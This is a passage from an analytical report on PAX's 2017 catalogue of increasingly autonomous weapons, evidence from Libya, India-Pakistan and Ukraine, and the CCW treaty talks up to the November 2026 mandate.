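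Slijper's warning about manufacturers' labels applies to his own entries. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, claimed in its 2017 data sheet that soldiers could operate this small loitering munition "manually or autonomously". Slijper quotes the phrase without establishing whether it covers the attack or only the flight. Some years later, the company's chief executive said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Bode and Watts (2023) quote him in *Loitering munitions* as a sign of where such weapons are heading. He is unlikely to have said this about a feature the company had sold since 2017, so the earlier claim probably referred to flight.

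Some of the evidence was also old. Slijper quotes a report that Sentry-Tech's maker, Rafael, "is now developing" a version that would need no human intervention, but that report dates from June 2007. A reader could easily mistake this ten-year-old plan for a recent step towards autonomy.

Slijper also gives no rule for choosing the 25 machines, so the catalogue cannot show which countries lead. Fourteen come from the United States or Israel. The two from China are an airport guard robot and the mosquito laser. None is Russian, although SIPRI found eight Russian types of automatic air defence system.

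SIPRI's survey is much more systematic. Boulanin and Verbruggen spent a year collecting data on 381 military systems from twelve arms-producing countries. They tried to find at least three independent sources for each system and graded the reliability of what they found. The dataset included 175 weapons, 195 unarmed systems, and 11 systems whose status was unclear.

Autonomy supported some part of targeting in 154 systems, the ones most relevant to PAX's limit. Of these, 49 could engage targets by themselves, 50 only advised an operator who made the decision, and 24 were surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed. For the remaining 31, or one in five, the researchers could not establish whether a person had to approve an attack.

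Most of the 49 were defences against incoming projectiles. Only four loitering munitions in service, all of them Israeli, could search for and attack targets with complete autonomy. Germany, Britain and the United States had each begun to develop similar weapons and then cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical trouble and partly because of the controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was also reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. This history fits poorly with the image of a slippery slope, since three major military powers stopped developing these weapons after they had started.

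SIPRI's data is also limited, since it is a snapshot, is not presented as complete, and excludes guided munitions such as Brimstone. But it led Boulanin and Verbruggen to advise delegates to stop treating LAWS as a general category and to examine how autonomy changes human control over particular functions. PAX's own examples support that advice, because which side of a line the Harop or the Super aEgis II falls on depends on the mode its operators have selected.

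### Did combat remove the human decision?

Loitering munitions have spread quickly since Slijper wrote the report. Bode and Watts, in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, cite research showing that the number of countries producing them rose from fewer than 10 in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022. The first models targeted radars, but 14 of the 24 models that Bode and Watts examined could be used against people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas.

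Most of these weapons still required a person to authorise the strike. By that measure, Slijper's forecast of a shrinking human role had not come true by 2023. But Bode and Watts argue that the quality of control has suffered, because an operator under pressure may trust a target the system suggests, or lack the information to question it. The operator would then still authorise the strike but contribute less and less to the decision.

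India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025. Pakistan said it had shot down 25 Harops, according to The War Zone's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* (2025). India announced that it had neutralised an air defence system at Lahore but did not say which weapon it had used. A week later, in Press Information Bureau's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), its government wrote that loitering munitions had each found and destroyed valuable targets, including radars, but did not name a model. SSPC (2025), an Indian research group, noted that unconfirmed reports mentioned the Harpy as well as the Harop.

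Armed forces seem to reserve the Harop's autonomous mode for attacking radars, so India may have used it that way, but it may equally have kept operators in control throughout. Debris can show that a Harop was used but not which mode it was in, because a Harop carries the equipment for both.

The same difficulty underlies a long dispute about Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that, during an offensive a year earlier by forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops. The Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target, is not in Slijper's catalogue. The panel added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage.

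The panel's wording does not establish that this was the first killing by an autonomous weapon, although many people took it that way. "Programmed to" describes what a weapon could do, and the "or" leaves open whether ordinary armed drones did the damage. The panel also wrote that the weapons had "remotely engaged" the troops, which could suggest that a person was operating them. The retreating side suffered heavy casualties, but Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that these systems had killed anyone.

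The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission. But Bode and Watts found that STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before the panel's report appeared. STM had a commercial reason to stress autonomy to buyers and later had its reputation as a reason to deny it, so neither statement is enough to establish what happened. Records of the operators' commands might be, but outsiders do not have them.

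Stronger claims have come from Ukraine, also about weapons that are not on Slijper's list. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, reports a Ukrainian industry figure's account of an attack by ten autonomous quadcopters in 2024. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), the drone maker who supplied the technology called the attack a test that Ukraine had never extended. He said this at a press conference that Ukraine's embassy arranged, and his account is weak evidence for the same reason as STM's.

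A Russian attack on 6 July 2026 left physical evidence that no operator was controlling the drone. The drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians, according to *New York Times* reporting recounted in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026). Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreck, according to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026). Without an antenna, no operator could have guided or stopped the drone. The wreck of a Harop or a Kargu-2 would not provide this evidence, because both carry a radio link whether or not anyone uses it.

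Even in this case, someone had sent the drone to that petrol station, and its software then aimed at propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The three people who died were sheltering nearby and were not its target, so this was not simply a machine deciding whom to kill. Human control ended at launch, much as it does with a Harpy, but the target here was a civilian site in a city rather than a military radar.

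The Zaporizhzhia drone's computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which hobbyists can buy for a few hundred dollars. The weapons in Slijper's catalogue mostly came from established arms companies, and some cost hundreds of millions to develop. In basic design, the drone is more like his example of the starfish robot than those weapons, because both the drone and the robot combine a camera with software trained on pictures of the target.

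## How the campaign used the report, and where the treaty effort stands

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used Slijper's paper to brief diplomats. On 13 November 2017, the first day of the formal talks, Daan Kayser presented it together with *Keeping Control* at the campaign's lunchtime side event in Geneva. That day's civil-society newsletter announced both, and Slijper's paper is still in the campaign's online resource library.

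One report covered the weapons and the other covered European governments' positions, so a delegate who had read both could ask a government that said autonomous weapons were far off how it would classify the Harpy.

Slijper's paper was probably the less prominent of the two at the event. In its flyer, the campaign said only that PAX would speak about European positions and the need for human control. Kayser also shared the ninety minutes with speakers from three other organisations, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used part of the time to show delegates *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons. Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, says the film played a central part in the press coverage of that fortnight's meetings.

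In its library summary, the campaign presents the paper more confidently than Slijper did. It repeats that the paper "shows the trend" towards autonomy, but leaves out his warning about manufacturers' labels and PAX's decision not to judge how much human control each machine allows.

### The first formal meeting

Eighty-six countries took part in the talks of 13 to 17 November 2017. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined the countries calling for a ban, raising their number from 19 to 22.

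There is no evidence that Slijper's paper persuaded any of these three governments, or any other. Brazil and Iraq announced their support in Monday morning's debate, before Kayser spoke at the side event. Uganda joined on Friday, after expressing concern earlier in the week about proliferation and an arms race. Slijper also asks what would happen if the weapons spread, but campaigners had been raising that concern for years.

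Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States remained strongly opposed to discussing a treaty or even politically binding measures. Britain and the United States thought it too early for a prohibition. Israel argued for a slow approach partly because of the weapons' "futuristic nature", although Slijper's catalogue included the Harpy, an existing Israeli weapon.

France and Germany took a middle position. They proposed a non-binding political declaration and a code of conduct, with support from the European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland. Venezuela, speaking for the more than 100 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, asked for negotiations on new law.

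States agreed to only ten more days of talks, in 2018, though the campaign had wanted at least four weeks. The agenda covered the characteristics of the weapons, the relationship between people and machines in developing and using them, and possible responses, but it did not require governments to say where they would draw a line.

### "Draw the line now"

In its briefing note for the April 2018 round, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told states to "draw the line now against unchecked autonomy in weapon systems". The phrase resembles Slijper's title, and the campaign reasons in a similar way. It starts from weapons that armed forces already use or are developing, infers a trend, and asks for a limit on autonomy in the critical functions.

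This resemblance does not show that the campaign took its wording from Slijper. PAX belonged to the campaign, so the two may have shaped their language together, and the metaphor was already common. Mary Wareham's main concern in *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems*, the lead article in the 13 November newsletter, is that fully autonomous weapons would cross a moral line. A week earlier, Canadian AI researchers had written of "a clear moral line" in a letter to their prime minister. The footnotes in the campaign's note do not mention PAX.

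In the note, the campaign also asked states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2019 banning the development, production and use of these weapons. It wanted governments to specify the human control that each attack requires, and to pass national bans without waiting for the treaty. If the CCW could not produce one, it wanted them to explore other routes. Wareham had already suggested in November that it might be time to leave "this inconclusive talk shop".

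The end of 2019 passed without a treaty, or even negotiations on one.

### What PAX did next

In *Slippery Slope* (2019), Slijper turned from the weapons to the companies that make them. PAX asked arms producers about their work on increasingly autonomous weapons and their policies on human control. It rated thirty companies "high concern" because they worked on relevant technology without showing PAX a clear policy on its limits. The rating therefore partly measures openness, since a company with strict internal rules could be rated poorly if it didn't disclose them.

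PAX had become more willing to classify, but it was classifying companies rather than weapons. Classifying companies is easier because it doesn't require deciding whether a person has meaningful control over a particular machine in a particular mode.

PAX updated its survey of European governments in *Crunch Time* (2018) and *Convergence?* (2019). Positions had begun to shift. In 2018 Austria became the first EU member to call for a ban, and the European Parliament asked for negotiations on a treaty to prohibit the weapons. Judging by the second update's title, PAX was now asking whether European governments' positions were converging.

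In *Increasing Complexity* (2023), PAX returned to the technology and examined the legal and moral implications of trends in autonomy. The legal part of Slijper's 2017 argument had most needed more work.

PAX had come to describe the problem as a current one by 2025, when it wrote in *Machines should not decide on life and death* that the consequences of artificial intelligence and increasingly autonomous weapons were visible in Gaza and Ukraine. It still used the phrase "increasingly autonomous", which leaves open whether any particular weapon there had crossed the line.

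### From a single ban to two tiers

In 2017, PAX and the campaign wanted a single ban, whose effect would have depended entirely on how states defined the banned weapons. A broad definition would have included air defences such as the Patriot, while one as narrow as France's would have banned almost nothing. A single ban would also have given states no rules for weapons just outside it.

The two-tier approach is a treaty design that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In its 2018 note, the campaign had already asked for something similar, a protocol that would prohibit LAWS and require meaningful human control over attacks. In November 2019 it proposed a fuller version, which combined a general duty to keep control over the use of force, specific prohibitions, and further duties for all other weapons that select and attack targets. The ICRC recommended its own combination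 of prohibitions and limits in May 2021.

This design handles the weapons in Slijper's catalogue better than his own definition does. States could keep the Patriot under rules on supervision, and the Harpy if they agreed on limits to how large an area it may search and for how long. If the treaty prohibited weapons that target people, as the ICRC and the campaign want, the unsupervised mode of the Super aEgis II would be illegal. Governments could settle these cases one by one without first agreeing on a general definition of "autonomous".

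But supporters of the two-tier approach disagree about what the first tier should prohibit. Some governments would prohibit only weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The law already bars armed forces from using such weapons, so this ban would add little, though it might push states to say which weapons they have in mind. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go further, because it would apply even to a weapon that could tell a soldier from a civilian.

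PAX's 2025 objection to the draft text was about this difference. Roos Boer of PAX, speaking for the campaign in Geneva, said the campaign was disappointed that the expert group's draft no longer had a general prohibition on using systems without meaningful human control. She also regretted that the draft now tied human control more explicitly to compliance with humanitarian law. In her view, the requirement for human control should also set limits based on what the international community finds ethically unacceptable, whether or not existing law forbids it. PAX dates her statement to 3 September 2025, but the campaign posted about it on the afternoon of 2 September, so she probably gave it that day.

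Boer's point follows from the ethical objection PAX had been raising since 2014, which a rule that only requires legal compliance does not address. PAX's difficulty is that governments find the legal argument much easier to accept because they are already bound by that law.

Boer welcomed the draft's limits on how armed forces may use the weapons, and asked states to keep almost all of that part as a basis for negotiations. One exception was a new provision that would merely limit machine learning in target selection while a weapon is in use. She thought this too weak to prevent people from losing their understanding and control of the weapon.

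### Support and opposition before the 2026 conference

States had mandated the expert group in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let governments work on the text without agreeing whether it would become law. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held this view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring project.

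António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. The CCW's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November in Geneva, was the obvious place to launch them.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. In 2017 France and Germany had considered a prohibition premature and proposed a political declaration, which Belgium supported.

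Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, described the plan in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). He also reported that on 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

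By the middle of the conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Support for new law has grown greatly since 2017, but the 98 states are not directly comparable with the 22 that were then calling for a ban, because a government can support a binding treaty that regulates autonomous weapons and prohibits very few of them.

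Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules. Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. Britain did not join the coalition of 50 either.

There is a serious argument for the American position, because humanitarian law already applies to every weapon and a state can act on it without waiting for others. But national controls can differ as widely as the definitions did in 2017, and other governments cannot rely on them. The opponents also have an interest in the outcome, since Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

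### The mandate of 21 November 2026

The conference began on Monday with Russia blocking the agenda, and it ended in the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. A clear majority had initially supported a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but under the consensus rule any of the 128 members could block it.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. By Thursday evening delegates had put brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts. Some wanted to "consider and formulate" a text instead of negotiating one, and to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared, but hardly anyone seemed to know what the term meant.

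Supporters of a treaty then made one concession after another. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

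Løvold wanted a treaty and was describing closed meetings, so his account of who objected to what should be read with some caution. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, confirmed the central point without naming the countries that objected. He told the news agency AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that states had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

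States adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The Associated Press also gives 2028 as the end date and reports that states did not commit to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise describes the instrument's legal force as undecided. The instrument could be a sixth protocol to the CCW, a political declaration or a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions.

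The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, since states now have to work on an instrument, not just its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

The mandate no longer contains the words that would have required prohibitions and restrictions, so the two-tier approach is now only an expectation. Thöni said the coming work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. His description follows the narrower version of the first tier, which would leave out PAX's ethical objection unless states add to that tier.

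Russia or the United States can still block the text of an instrument, and can block it again when members decide whether to make it binding. Løvold concludes that states serious about the harm from these weapons must now act outside the CCW. The 2017 newsletter had already noted that after the CCW failed to act decisively on landmines and cluster munitions, national bans in a few countries led to separate treaties against both. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind either country only if that country joined.
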